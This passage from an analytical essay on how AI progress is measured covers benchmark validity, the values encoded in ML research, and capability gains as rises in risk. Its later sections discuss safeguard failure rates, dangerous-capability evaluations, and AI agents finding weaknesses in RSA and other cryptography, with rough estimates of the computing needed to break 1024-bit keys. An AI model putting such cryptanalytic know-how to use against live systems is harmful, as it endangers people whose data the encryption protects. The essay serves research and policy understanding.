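Hendrycks was also a senior author of the test that followed when MMLU became too easy. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 2,500 questions by nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, the project first had a working title along the lines of "The Last Stand". The final name is milder, but it still suggests that a system with a high score needs no further testing.

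The exam's questions are difficult and often specialized. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks which syllables in a verse of Psalm 104 are closed, based on recent research into how medieval scholars pronounced Biblical Hebrew. Every question has a short answer that a grader can check. The organizers excluded open-ended questions, requests for proofs and anything about ethics, so the exam leaves out much of scholars' work.

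Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam also had to test each question on several leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A question with a written answer qualified only if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if all but one did. Over 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that went on to human reviewers. GPT-4o's later score of 2.7% partly reflected this selection, as Phan and colleagues say. The score did not estimate how much of humanity's knowledge the model had.

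The paper also cautions that success on the exam "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or 'artificial general intelligence'", and it calls the exam "far from the last benchmark for AI". Kevin Zhou, a Berkeley physicist and one of the contributors, told *The New York Times* that taking an exam is very different from working as a researcher, The Decoder reports. The Center for AI Policy's *Humanity's Last Exam* defends the name by arguing that the exam is probably the last general knowledge test that humans will write and score. Humans wrote the exam, but o3-mini, another OpenAI model, graded the answers.

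The designers have since toned down the wording. Their 2025 abstract called the exam "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". The version published in *Nature* in January 2026 is titled *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, and its abstract keeps the exam's name but replaces "final" with "expert-level". The best models were scoring around 50% by then, according to Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam*. A month later, Texas A&M University (2026) was still explaining to readers that the "apocalyptic name" was not meant to suggest the end of human relevance.

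### A review of 445 benchmarks

These three benchmarks are famous, and famous tests may have grander names than others. Bean and colleagues looked at a much wider range, starting with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

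One reviewer coded each paper with a detailed questionnaire about what the benchmark measured, how it chose its tasks, how it scored them and what its designers claimed. A second reviewer sorted the responses into simpler categories for counting. Reviewers repeated the process for 46 randomly chosen papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of options. On a yes-or-no question, that score would mean the reviewers agreed about 76% of the time. The percentages in the review are therefore reasonable estimates, but differences of a few points are weak evidence.

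Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so about 41% of the papers gave an uncontested definition.

A contested definition is not necessarily a fault. People disagree about what "harmlessness" means, and a designer who picks one meaning and states it has done readers a service. A missing definition is worse, though the test may still be good. Other results are more troubling:

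- Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark.
- Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- In 12.3%, the designers took all their questions from whatever datasets were readily at hand.

Questions chosen for convenience can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. AI researchers often borrow questions from AIME, an American math competition. It does not allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues point out that a high score on it does not predict how well a language model handles large numbers.

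The review covers only conference papers, so it leaves out many tests that companies design and publish themselves, such as FrontierCode. It shows that nearly half of the papers give no reason to believe that the test measures what its name describes. It doesn't establish how many of the 445 benchmarks measure the wrong thing, which would require new experiments on each one.

### Why equal gains in score can be unequal gains in capability

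Even when a benchmark is well named, its points are not equal units the way kilograms are, so a one-point gain can represent different amounts of improvement at different parts of the scale.

Suppose a math test has 50 questions on addition, 20 on algebra, 20 from international olympiads and 10 that no one has solved. A system that can only add scores 50%. Its successor also learns algebra and scores 70%, and the next one also solves the olympiad problems and scores 90%. A chart would show two equal gains of 20 points, although most people would call the second a far greater advance. If the designer had included 5 algebra questions and 35 olympiad questions, the same two gains would have been 5 and 35 points. The three systems rank the same on both tests, but the gaps between their scores depend on how many questions of each kind the designer chose.

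This is one reason to trust rankings more than the size of a gain, such as the 16.7-point difference between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 on FrontierCode.

Guessing distorts the scale further. If a test taker can answer a share k of MMLU's questions without guessing and guesses the rest at random, the expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. The crowd workers' 34.5% then corresponds to answering about 13% of the questions without guessing, and GPT-3's 43.9% to about 25%. GPT-3's score is a little over a quarter higher than the crowd workers', but by this estimate it answered about twice as many questions without guessing.

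The same problem affects scores near zero on Humanity's Last Exam. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options, so random guessing on those alone could earn up to 4.8% of the total score. That is more than GPT-4o's 2.7% or Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 4.1%. A later model could gain two points just by matching chance on questions chosen because earlier models failed them. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are not strong signs of progress.

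The selection also complicates comparisons between models. On the questions without images, o3-mini scored 13.4% and o1 7.8%. Contributors had screened questions against o1 but not against o3-mini, so the screening may explain part of the gap. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out that the main score gives no credit for "I don't know", so a model can raise its score by guessing on questions where it used to give that answer.

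At the top of the scale, the difficulty is that the answer key may be wrong. In an audit of 200 questions, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with about 15.4% of the official answers, even after the question writers had a chance to respond. Some of those experts may be wrong, but when a model's score rises from 85% to 95%, it is hard to tell whether the model has learned more about the subject or just gives more of the disputed answers.

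Raji and colleagues also quote Kiri Wagstaff, a machine learning researcher, who argues that an 80% success rate at classifying irises may be good enough for botanists, while someone who wants to eat a wild mushroom needs 99% or more. Her complaint is as much about the benefit step as about measurement, because it concerns how much harm an error does. It also shows why an average over unrelated tests, such as a GLUE score, is hard to interpret.

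### Do scores that move together answer the objection?

The best reply to this objection is that nobody has to rely on one test. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and researchers can use scores on a group of tests to predict performance on tasks outside it. If the tests have different faults, a combination should be more reliable than any single one. On this view, faults in individual tests are weak grounds for doubting an improvement that dozens of tests show.

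In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis posted online in February 2026, Kearns (2025) tries to work out what different benchmarks have in common. Social scientists had already studied language models with latent factor models, which psychologists use for human intelligence tests. These explain a large set of scores by a few underlying capabilities that nobody observes directly. Computer scientists had instead reduced many scores to a few numbers and used them to predict results on new tasks.

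Kearns found the same weakness in both. Bigger models are better at almost everything, so the calculated "capability" is often little more than the size of the model. Similarly, if researchers tested children aged 4 to 14 on vocabulary and running, the two scores would rise together because of age, and it would be a mistake to infer a single talent behind both.

The thesis therefore puts size into the model separately. With only one capability, a simplified version looks like this:

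s = λc + e

c = g(N) + u

Here s is a model's score on a test, c is its capability, λ is how strongly the test depends on that capability, and e is measurement error. N is the model's number of parameters (its adjustable values), g(N) is the capability expected from a model of that size, and u is whatever makes this model better or worse than expected. An ordinary latent factor model has only the first equation, so it can't separate g(N) from u. According to Kearns, the other approach leaves out e and so treats flukes in the scores as capability.

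Kearns fitted the full version to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard. It described the scores better than an ordinary factor model on measures that penalize unnecessary complexity, and the dominant factor that seemed to represent size disappeared. It also predicted scores on benchmarks outside the original set more accurately than the computer scientists' method did. This is progress on the measurement problem because it lets researchers use data to check whether a test measures what its name suggests.

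The reply works well for the broad claim that newer models are more capable. If a model's scores predict how it will do on tests that its makers had not seen, it has probably gained something beyond any one dataset. The reply works less well for the specific abilities in benchmark names. If scores on a reasoning test correlate as strongly with scores on a vocabulary test as with scores on another reasoning test, the test has convergent validity but no discriminant validity. A higher score on it is then evidence of general improvement, not of improvement in reasoning specifically.

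Combining tests also removes only the faults that they don't share. If most of them consist of short English questions with known answers, averaging a hundred will not show how a model performs on longer tasks, in other languages, or on questions without known answers. Predicting one benchmark from others is also very different from predicting how well a model will do the things Kearns says people care about, such as filing taxes or teaching children mathematics. Those predictions need results from people doing such work with the models.

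The objection is strongest against statements like "the model understands language" when the evidence is a score on a test named for language understanding. It is much weaker against a plain report that a model answered 90% of a set of exam questions correctly. A badly named test also gives no reason to think that a model lacks the ability in the name, because that conclusion would also go beyond what the test shows.

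## The objection that progress is defined by the values of a few

A system can improve on a test that measures exactly what its name describes without the improvement being good for everyone the system affects. A more accurate face recognition system is useful to the police department that buys it, but whether it is good for the people walking past the camera depends on how the police use it and whose faces it still gets wrong. Critics who make this objection can accept that a capability gain is real. They dispute the inference that the gain is a benefit, asking for whom it is an improvement and who decided to count it as one.

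### What 100 influential papers gave as their reasons

The main evidence comes from Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*. They took the 100 most cited papers from two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion line by line and labeled over 3,500 sentences with the values each sentence promoted. They define a value as a property that people consider desirable in a certain kind of thing. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature, added values as they found them, and finished with 59.

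Performance was the most common value, promoted in 96% of the papers. Efficiency, quantitative evidence, generalization and building on past work each appeared in 84% to 89% of them, and novelty in 77%. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

It is hardly surprising that people who build a new method say it performs well. The reasons they gave for building it are more informative:

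| How the paper connects its work to a need in society | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Mentions no such need | 68% |
| Mentions a need but does not justify the connection | 17% |
| Justifies the connection to some extent | 11% |
| Justifies it rigorously | 4% |

About a third of the 100 papers mentioned a social need, and 15% made some case that the work would help meet it. One paper discussed possible harm, another mentioned it in passing, and the other 98 did not mention it. Those 98 included papers on identifying people in images, swapping faces and synthesizing video.

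Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Two annotators independently labeled 40% of the papers. They agreed 87.0% of the time about which values a sentence promoted, but kappa for the values in each paper was only 0.45. Kappa was 0.60 for social need and 0.79 for possible harm. The finding that papers almost never mention harm is therefore the most reliable result, while a gap of a few points between values such as generalization and efficiency means little. Earlier versions of the study also gave different numbers. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) cites a 2021 version in which 87% of papers promoted performance, and *Automating Ambiguity* (Birhane, 2021), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, counts 67 values.

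In the papers they studied, Birhane and colleagues found "success", "progress" and "improvement" used as synonyms for performance and accuracy. The same words could equally describe a safer system, or one designed with help from the people it affects. Nobody in the sample argued for the narrower usage, apparently because they didn't think it needed an argument.

### An average can rise while some people lose

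Accuracy looks like a neutral standard, but someone has to decide whose errors count and how much. Birhane and colleagues found that papers consistently averaged over individual predictions, gave each the same weight, and did not discuss alternatives. If a share w of the test examples comes from one group of people and the rest from another, overall accuracy is

A = w·A₁ + (1 − w)·A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the system's accuracy for each group. Suppose 90% of the recordings in a speech recognition test come from speakers of a majority dialect and 10% from speakers of a minority dialect. The old system gets 90% of the words right for both. A new one gets 94% right for the majority and 70% for the minority. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 94 + 0.1 × 70 = 91.6%, a gain of 1.6 points and perhaps a new state of the art, although one speaker in ten now meets three times as many errors.

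If the designer had given the two groups equal weight, the score would have been 82% instead of 90%. Equal weighting isn't neutral either, since it makes each minority speaker count nine times as much as a majority speaker, and the recordings don't determine which average is right.

Something like this has happened with filters for abusive language. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) cites several papers that found that toxicity classifiers, and methods for making language models less toxic, harm users from racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. A developer could still truthfully report that such a filter had improved on its benchmark.

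Efficiency has the same ambiguity. Only 15% of the papers that promoted efficiency valued needing few resources, although the word suggests a benefit to people with little money or old computers. Many presented efficiency as a way to train larger models or use larger datasets, and none offered evidence that it helped communities with few resources. Birhane and colleagues conclude that the field defines its main values in ways that concentrate power. They also report that the share of papers with corporate authors or funding rose from 45% in 2008/09 to 79% in 2018/19.

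These two findings are consistent with each other, but the study doesn't show that the values expressed in the papers changed as the companies arrived, because it leaves comparisons of values between the two periods to future work. Researchers may have cared about performance just as much when universities paid for nearly everything.

### How deep learning came to look like the better method

In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2020), the philosopher Ravit Dotan and the computer scientist Smitha Milli explain how the criteria for judging work in a field can come to favor a few. They examine the rise of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. In the usual account, a deep learning system entered the ImageNet competition in 2012 and made errors on 16.4% of the images, about ten percentage points fewer than the runner-up. By 2014 nearly every entry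 used deep learning.

Dotan and Milli accept the ImageNet result and ask why it converted the field to deep learning. Jürgen Schmidhuber's team had already won four computer vision competitions with deep learning in the preceding 16 months, with much less effect on the field. Deep learning was also weaker than other methods at causal, logical and probabilistic reasoning, but few people treated those failures as decisive. ImageNet differed from competing benchmarks mostly in size. Its 2010 competition had 1,461,406 images in 1,000 classes, while PASCAL VOC, the better established contest, had 19,737 images in 20 classes.

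Dataset size matters to the argument because methods differ in how much they gain from data. Suppose method A's error rate falls from 20% after training on a thousand examples to 15% after a million, while method B's falls from 40% to 5%. Which method is better depends on how much data there will be. A contest with more than a million images favors B. Once B has won, researchers collect bigger datasets, companies build chips and software suited to B, and the next contest favors it even more. The winners in 2012 wrote that their results "can be improved simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets" (GPUs are the chips that deep learning runs on). The computing power behind leading AI results doubled about every two years until then and about every three and a half months afterward.

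The field adopted a new method and a new standard together, and by that standard the change looked like plain progress. Dotan and Milli argue that the standard had social drawbacks that the error rate didn't measure. Expensive chips favor large companies and rich countries, huge datasets can conflict with privacy, and heavy computation uses energy. A researcher who cared about these drawbacks could reasonably have measured progress as accuracy for a given amount of computing, as the Allen Institute for AI later proposed under the name "Green AI".

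The stable rankings that Hardt cites in defense of benchmarks do not refute this argument. ImageNot is as large as ImageNet, so it can show that the same methods perform best on other large datasets, but not which methods would perform best on small ones.

Events after 2020 are a better reply to the objection. Dotan and Milli could still list logical reasoning among deep learning's weak areas, but deep learning systems now write proofs that a computer can check. Deep learning later succeeded at problems its early contests left out, so it had more in its favor than contest rules that suited it. In hindsight, the bet on scale was a good one, at least for capability. The objection's point about power has held up better. Few groups can afford to train a leading model, and the model behind OpenAI's mathematics papers was private.

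Low prices would not remove this dependence entirely. Dotan and Milli compare golden rice, a crop genetically modified to supply vitamin A, with local plants that already contain it. Even if the rice is cheap, farmers who adopt it come to rely on its suppliers.

### Lists of capabilities in company marketing

Reliance on a supplier is also a theme of *A natural language interface for everyday life* (Zhang, Blodgett and Markl, 2026), which examines how companies present capabilities to customers. The three researchers searched the websites of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and collected as much material about the companies' models as they could find, including technical reports, news releases and videos. They concentrated on models released in 2024 and 2025. Each read separate parts, wrote notes and brought observations to weekly meetings. They interpreted the material rather than counting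 patterns in it, so the study can't show how common a pattern is.

They describe a pattern of long lists that group unlike things. OpenAI's examples for GPT-5 included both "poetry" and "understanding cancer risk". One page about ChatGPT offered prompts asking for a non-slip yoga mat and an explanation of nostalgia suitable for a kindergartener. Meta listed six capabilities on which people had evaluated Llama 3: English, reasoning, coding, Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese.

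Zhang and colleagues argue that such lists make very different activities look interchangeable. Explaining nostalgia to a child is part of a relationship, and its success depends on the child, the adult and their shared history. In the list it becomes a unit of output, like a shopping recommendation. They trace this language to an older habit of describing workers as bundles of skills, with "listening", "Photoshop" and "French" side by side on a résumé. Employers used to tell people to acquire such skills, whereas AI companies now invite people to rent them.

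Tables of benchmark scores take this further, because numbers make unlike things look comparable. Rows for difficult academic questions, fixing software and OpenAI's own "economically important tasks" all show percentages. Meta and Google list prices in the same tables as scores. The November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 is a milder example, since the improvements it lists in "coding, reasoning, and vision" combine an occupation, a mental process and a sense.

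Zhang and colleagues deliberately set aside whether the models can do what the lists claim. In their view, the lists have their effect "regardless of whether the claims contained in them are true, false, or hyped up". A critic who shows that a model writes bad poetry has accepted that poetry is something to score, and has no objection left if the next model writes good poetry.

This separates their objection from complaints about exaggeration, but it also makes the objection hard to test. A list is the obvious way to present the many uses of a general-purpose product, and it doesn't imply that the uses are interchangeable, any more than a hardware store's catalog implies that paint and hammers are. Some of the wider claims, such as that this language helps to justify layoffs and lower wages, are about effects on employers and workers, which a close reading of websites can't establish. The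 analysis is most persuasive about the score tables, where the companies put unlike things on one scale. It covers marketing by four American firms, which Zhang and colleagues call a partial view, and companies have an obvious reason to make their products sound useful for everything.

### Accuracy serves more than one set of values

People with very different values want medical scans read correctly, and fewer translation errors help an aid worker, an advertiser and someone writing to a grandparent. If nearly every influential paper promotes performance, one explanation is that performance is useful to almost everybody, which is the defenders' argument from general usefulness. Researchers in other areas of computing share the emphasis. Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, used word lists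 to look for ten values in 226,600 abstracts and found that people who design processors and operating systems stress performance, along with efficiency.

Dotan and Milli answer that accuracy is often worth having, but people disagree about what one may do to get it and what one should give up for it. US regulators have told lenders that they can't refuse people a loan for being single, even if the data show that single people repay less reliably. The rule gives up some accuracy for the sake of equal treatment. Someone turned down for a loan may also prefer a slightly less accurate system whose reasons a person can check. A researcher who treats accuracy as the default has taken a side in these conflicts, perhaps without noticing.

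The objection is a good one when a system makes decisions about people. It is much weaker for predicting the shape of a protein or proving a theorem, where it is hard to name anyone who would benefit from a wrong answer. Critics can still ask who will own the resulting drug or be able to use the model, but a different accuracy measure would not settle those questions about distribution.

### Whether famous papers represent the field

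Most papers receive few citations, but Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose 100 highly cited ones. They argue that famous papers both reflect and shape what a community values. Authors write conference papers to persuade reviewers from that community, and a page limit forces them to choose what to stress. Citations then show which papers other researchers took up. This supports conclusions about what the field treats as model work, but not the claim that 68% of machine learning papers ignore social needs. The sample also ends in 2019, before NeurIPS began requiring statements about social impact.

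No later study repeats the method exactly, but a few are close enough to be useful. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, analyzed 101,919 AI papers posted online between 2014 and 2024. They used a language model to extract each paper's main research question and a classifier to label whether it concerned society, which included topics such as fairness, health care and misinformation. About 12% did, with no clear trend over the decade. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 15% of famous papers that justified a link to a social need, since a paper can justify such a link without making it the main question. But nothing in it suggests that ordinary papers are much more concerned with society than famous ones, even though the collection included a category devoted to computers and society.

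Markus and colleagues also found that teams made up only of computer scientists chose a societal question 8% of the time, compared with 35% for teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars. Yet the latter teams' share of all societal questions fell from 28.5% in 2014 to 5.8% in 2024, and computer scientists have taken over most of this work. This suggests that computer scientists do care about society, but also that their profession increasingly decides what caring about it involves.

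The closest comparison for harm is Silva and Oduro's study of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, which used language models to classify titles and abstracts. Of the papers on AI ethics, 77.8% mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 11.3% of those on AI safety, which they defined as research on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. The ethics and safety papers that mentioned harm make up about 5% of the collection. The share of all papers that discuss harm may be higher, because Silva and Oduro did not code the remaining papers for harm, and abstracts leave out much of what a paper discusses.

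The 11.3% figure needs careful reading because Silva and Oduro did not count a mention of catastrophic risk alone as harm to people. A paper about preventing an engineered pandemic could therefore be counted as not mentioning such harm. They also found that none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities in its abstract, while 77 ethics papers did. They acknowledge that their definitions classify most research on social bias as ethics, which accounts for part of this difference. By a second measure that doesn't depend on those labels, only three of 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. It is fair to infer that researchers classify such harm as "bias". It is plausible that they also consider it less serious, but showing this would require evidence about how they rank the two.

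### Silence about harm

A paper can leave out harm for ordinary reasons. NeurIPS tells authors, in instructions reproduced in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), that it expects many papers to be foundational and not tied to particular applications. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026), which presents a way to get more varied output from a model, answers the question on social impact with "N/A" for that reason, and adds that any impact would come from the systems that use the method. One can disagree with this division of labor without thinking that the people who follow it deny that AI does harm. Markus and colleagues note that surveys consistently find that AI researchers believe ethics is important.

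Authors also change their emphasis to suit their audience. For *Research Borderlands*, Bhatt, August and Antoniak (2025) interviewed ten researchers who write for more than one field. Nine said they reframe a paper's contributions when they move it from one field to another. For example, a researcher might start with a social problem for one conference and an accuracy table for the next.

Critics can accept all of this, because their claim is about the community's norms. If authors drop the social problem when they write for NeurIPS, they show what they think its reviewers reward. Birhane and colleagues add that none of the papers explained why it could not discuss harm, which they find especially striking in papers on contentious applications such as face-swapping. The critics seem right about this, since the 98% is good evidence of a norm up to 2019, though it is very weak evidence of what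 the researchers privately believed.

### Who chooses and who benefits

The critics' case combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a small group chooses the criteria, which the citation patterns, the corporate ties and the cost of computing all support. The second is that the resulting gains go mainly to that group. The evidence for this is much thinner, because hardly any of it tracks who benefits from a capability gain in practice. A small group can choose a criterion that benefits many other people. Charles Wayne's program at DARPA chose a score for speech recognition without consulting the public, and people who can't type have benefited from it.

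To test the second claim, researchers would have to report results separately for each group a system affects, then look at what happened to those groups once the system was in use. Some researchers have begun to work on the choice of criteria. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) treats a benchmark as an incentive for AI companies, warns that combining its items badly can draw effort away from capabilities that matter for people's welfare, and uses data on what workers want. It acknowledges that its preference for workers is a position rather than a fact. Dotan and Milli, drawing on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, raise the possibility that laypeople should have a say too. Laypeople might well put accuracy first, but they would have been consulted, and a company that called the next gain "progress" could point to people besides its own engineers who had agreed to the standard.

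Zhang and colleagues would not be satisfied with a benchmark weighted by workers' wishes, because it still cuts work into separate tasks and scores a machine on each. They want people to contest the conditions of their work directly, for instance by organizing. The critics therefore disagree about the remedy. Some think better criteria, chosen by more people, could justify calling a capability gain "progress", while Zhang and colleagues think the problem starts with treating a list of capabilities as the thing to improve.

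## The objection that a capability gain can be a rise in risk

People who worry about dangerous AI can accept that a capability gain is real and useful and still doubt that it leaves the world better off, because it may also increase risk. A model that helps a hospital find flaws in its software can also help a criminal find them and break into the hospital's computers.

### Differential safety progress

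People who hold this view care about whether safety improves faster than the dangers from greater capability grow. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) uses the term "differential safety progress" for technical improvements that disproportionately benefit the safety of AI systems compared with their other properties.

A simple formula shows why the comparison matters. The harm to expect from misuse in a year is roughly

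H = a × q × h

where a is the number of attempts, q is the share that get past the safeguards, and h is the average harm that a successful attempt does. Suppose a company's old safeguards stopped 90% of attempts and its new ones stop 95%, which halves q. If the new model is also skilled enough to double h, the expected harm is the same as before. If it triples h, the harm rises by half. In either case the company can truthfully report that its safeguards fail half as often.

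Some capability gains barely raise risk. A better transcription model, for instance, gives an attacker very little help. General-purpose models cause more concern because a company can hardly make one a better chemistry tutor without also teaching it more of the chemistry a poisoner could use.

### Why a high score can be a warning

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something hazardous, such as help build a biological weapon or break into a protected network. Companies use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. In September 2026, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity capabilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The same level of skill would have been a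 selling point if it had been measured on a product test.

Benchmarks of capability and benchmarks of risk can contain similar questions. MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, includes virology and computer security. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that an attacker might use. A correct answer about a virus can count in a model's favor on MMLU and against it on WMDP.

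Ren and colleagues inverted the WMDP scores, so that a higher figure meant less hazardous knowledge, and measured their correlation with general capability across a set of chat models. The correlations were −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cybersecurity, so the more capable models nearly always knew more of the hazardous material. This is good evidence that such knowledge grows with general knowledge unless someone takes steps to prevent it. It is weaker evidence about actual attacks, which also require equipment, practice and intent.

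The two kinds of test also need different evidence. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) distinguishes most AI research, which demonstrates what a system can do, from safety research, which has to show what nobody can make it do. A coding assistant that succeeds 99.9% of the time is excellent, but a safeguard with the same success rate may not be, since the other 0.1% could include a request that leads to a catastrophe.

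Ordinary testing can't settle the matter either. If a safeguard withstands 1,000 independent attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (after n tests without a failure, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/n). Over a billion requests of the same kind, that rate would produce three million failures. Real attackers also look for requests that work instead of choosing them at random.

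Weak prompting on a product test makes a model look worse than it is, and its maker has a strong incentive to correct that. But on a dangerous-capability evaluation, the same weak prompting makes the model look safer.

### Codebreaking as an advance and as a hazard

In cryptography, a discovery that counts as progress often also creates a security problem for someone. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on a public number N that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who factors N into those primes can work out the private key. Researchers gauge RSA's security by trying to factor published challenge numbers, as *New RSA number factored* explains.

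The factoring record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit challenge number with the help of the company's Devin agent. On September 19, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit one with Claude. Anyone can check this result without trusting Anthropic's account by multiplying the two primes printed in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). The 896-bit factorization took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, using existing software that Claude had helped adapt for GPUs, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026).

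Weis's own page describes the result in one plain sentence. Other writers chose more dramatic words. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, counted "two records in 16 days". *Scientific American* introduced Lu's earlier result, the subject of Hall's *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, as a way "to break part of a popular encryption protocol". That description is too alarming, since a challenge number doesn't protect anyone's data.

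How alarming the records should be depends on how much harder real keys are. The work needed by the best known method for ordinary computers, the number field sieve, grows roughly as

W(N) ≈ exp(1.923 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, the 896-bit number took about seven times as much work as the 829-bit one. A 1024-bit key would take about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit number, or 900 GPU-years, which a data center with 10,000 GPUs could supply in about five weeks. The estimate is rough because the formula leaves out memory and a late stage of the calculation that is hard to spread across machines. But it fits Weis's warning, reported by Ivezic, that many organizations with fleets of GPUs could now break such keys. A 2048-bit key would take about 35 billion times as much work as the September record, so breaking one with this method is still far from feasible.

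In November, Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA that its AI agents had found with cryptographers. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that one made it easier to forge signatures and the other made it easier to factor keys. *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* (McPherrin, 2026) points out that the web gave up keys of this size over a decade ago and now uses at least 2048 bits. The result is therefore mostly interesting research for someone who runs a website, but it gives the owner of an old machine that still relies on a 1024-bit key a reason to replace the machine.

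A single paragraph can describe a capability gain as both progress and a rise in risk. In the summary of its July post *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic says that one of its new attacks "significantly weakens HAWK", a digital signature scheme, and two sentences later calls the findings "substantial research advances". HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Birch (2026) recounts in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw in about 60 hours, working largely on its own. For the smallest test version of HAWK, the attack cut the work of recovering a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million.

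This wording is not necessarily spin. Cryptographers have always treated a successful attack as a contribution, because they want to learn of a weakness from a colleague before someone exploits it. HAWK was still a candidate for a US government standard, and its designers withdrew it, so the attack probably prevented harm.

Anthropic and OpenAI's December findings are less comfortable because they concern cryptography already in use. On December 2, three federal bodies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some current cryptography, but said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the National Security Agency, one of the three, issued its own notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic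 and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). By the end of the week, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) were reporting in *The world is not ending* that the government and the companies were trying to calm people down.

One of those efforts was a joint statement on December 5 by Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, with "recent advances in cryptography" in its title. The statement itself describes "weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet", which researchers at the two companies found separately while testing unreleased models. The companies say the weaknesses have always existed and aren't an immediate threat to the public. Yet they have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone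 develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

These precautions are better evidence of how a company regards the findings than the choice between "advances" and "weaknesses". A company that saw the findings as only good news would publish them, as OpenAI did with its 722 mathematics manuscripts. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking a weakness in an algorithm that the companies do not name, whereas anyone can check Weis's two primes.

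A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca helps to show what the overall effect depends on. Data are in danger if

x + y > z

where x is the number of years they must stay secret, y is the time it takes to switch to stronger encryption, and z is the time until attackers can break the old kind. The secrecy period x matters because attackers can copy encrypted files now and read them later. If a clinic must protect its records for 20 years and needs three years to switch, it is already late unless the old encryption will hold for 23.

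An AI system that finds a weakness shortens z if attackers learn of it or find it with models of their own. The warning can also shorten y. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch to post-quantum cryptography in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. Post-quantum cryptography relies on different mathematics. The December findings will have made the internet safer if enough other organizations also hurry, but more dangerous if attackers exploit the findings first.

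### Ren and colleagues' test for safetywashing

If some capability gains raise risk, it becomes important to know whether a company has made its models safer or only more capable. Safetywashing means presenting a capability gain as an advance in safety. In 2024, Ren and colleagues asked how many popular safety benchmarks would allow it. The team included Dan Hendrycks, a senior author of both MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam. Their method has five steps:

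1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and the math word problems of GSM8K, in a matrix B with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. They rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark would count for more just because its scores were more spread out.
3. They calculated the first principal component, PC₁, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the scores.
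4. They gave each model i a capabilities score, (B · PC₁)ᵢ. These ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for a large one from the French company Mistral in the part of the list that they printed.
5. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the capabilities scores and the scores on each safety benchmark.

Spearman correlation compares rankings. If there are no ties, it is

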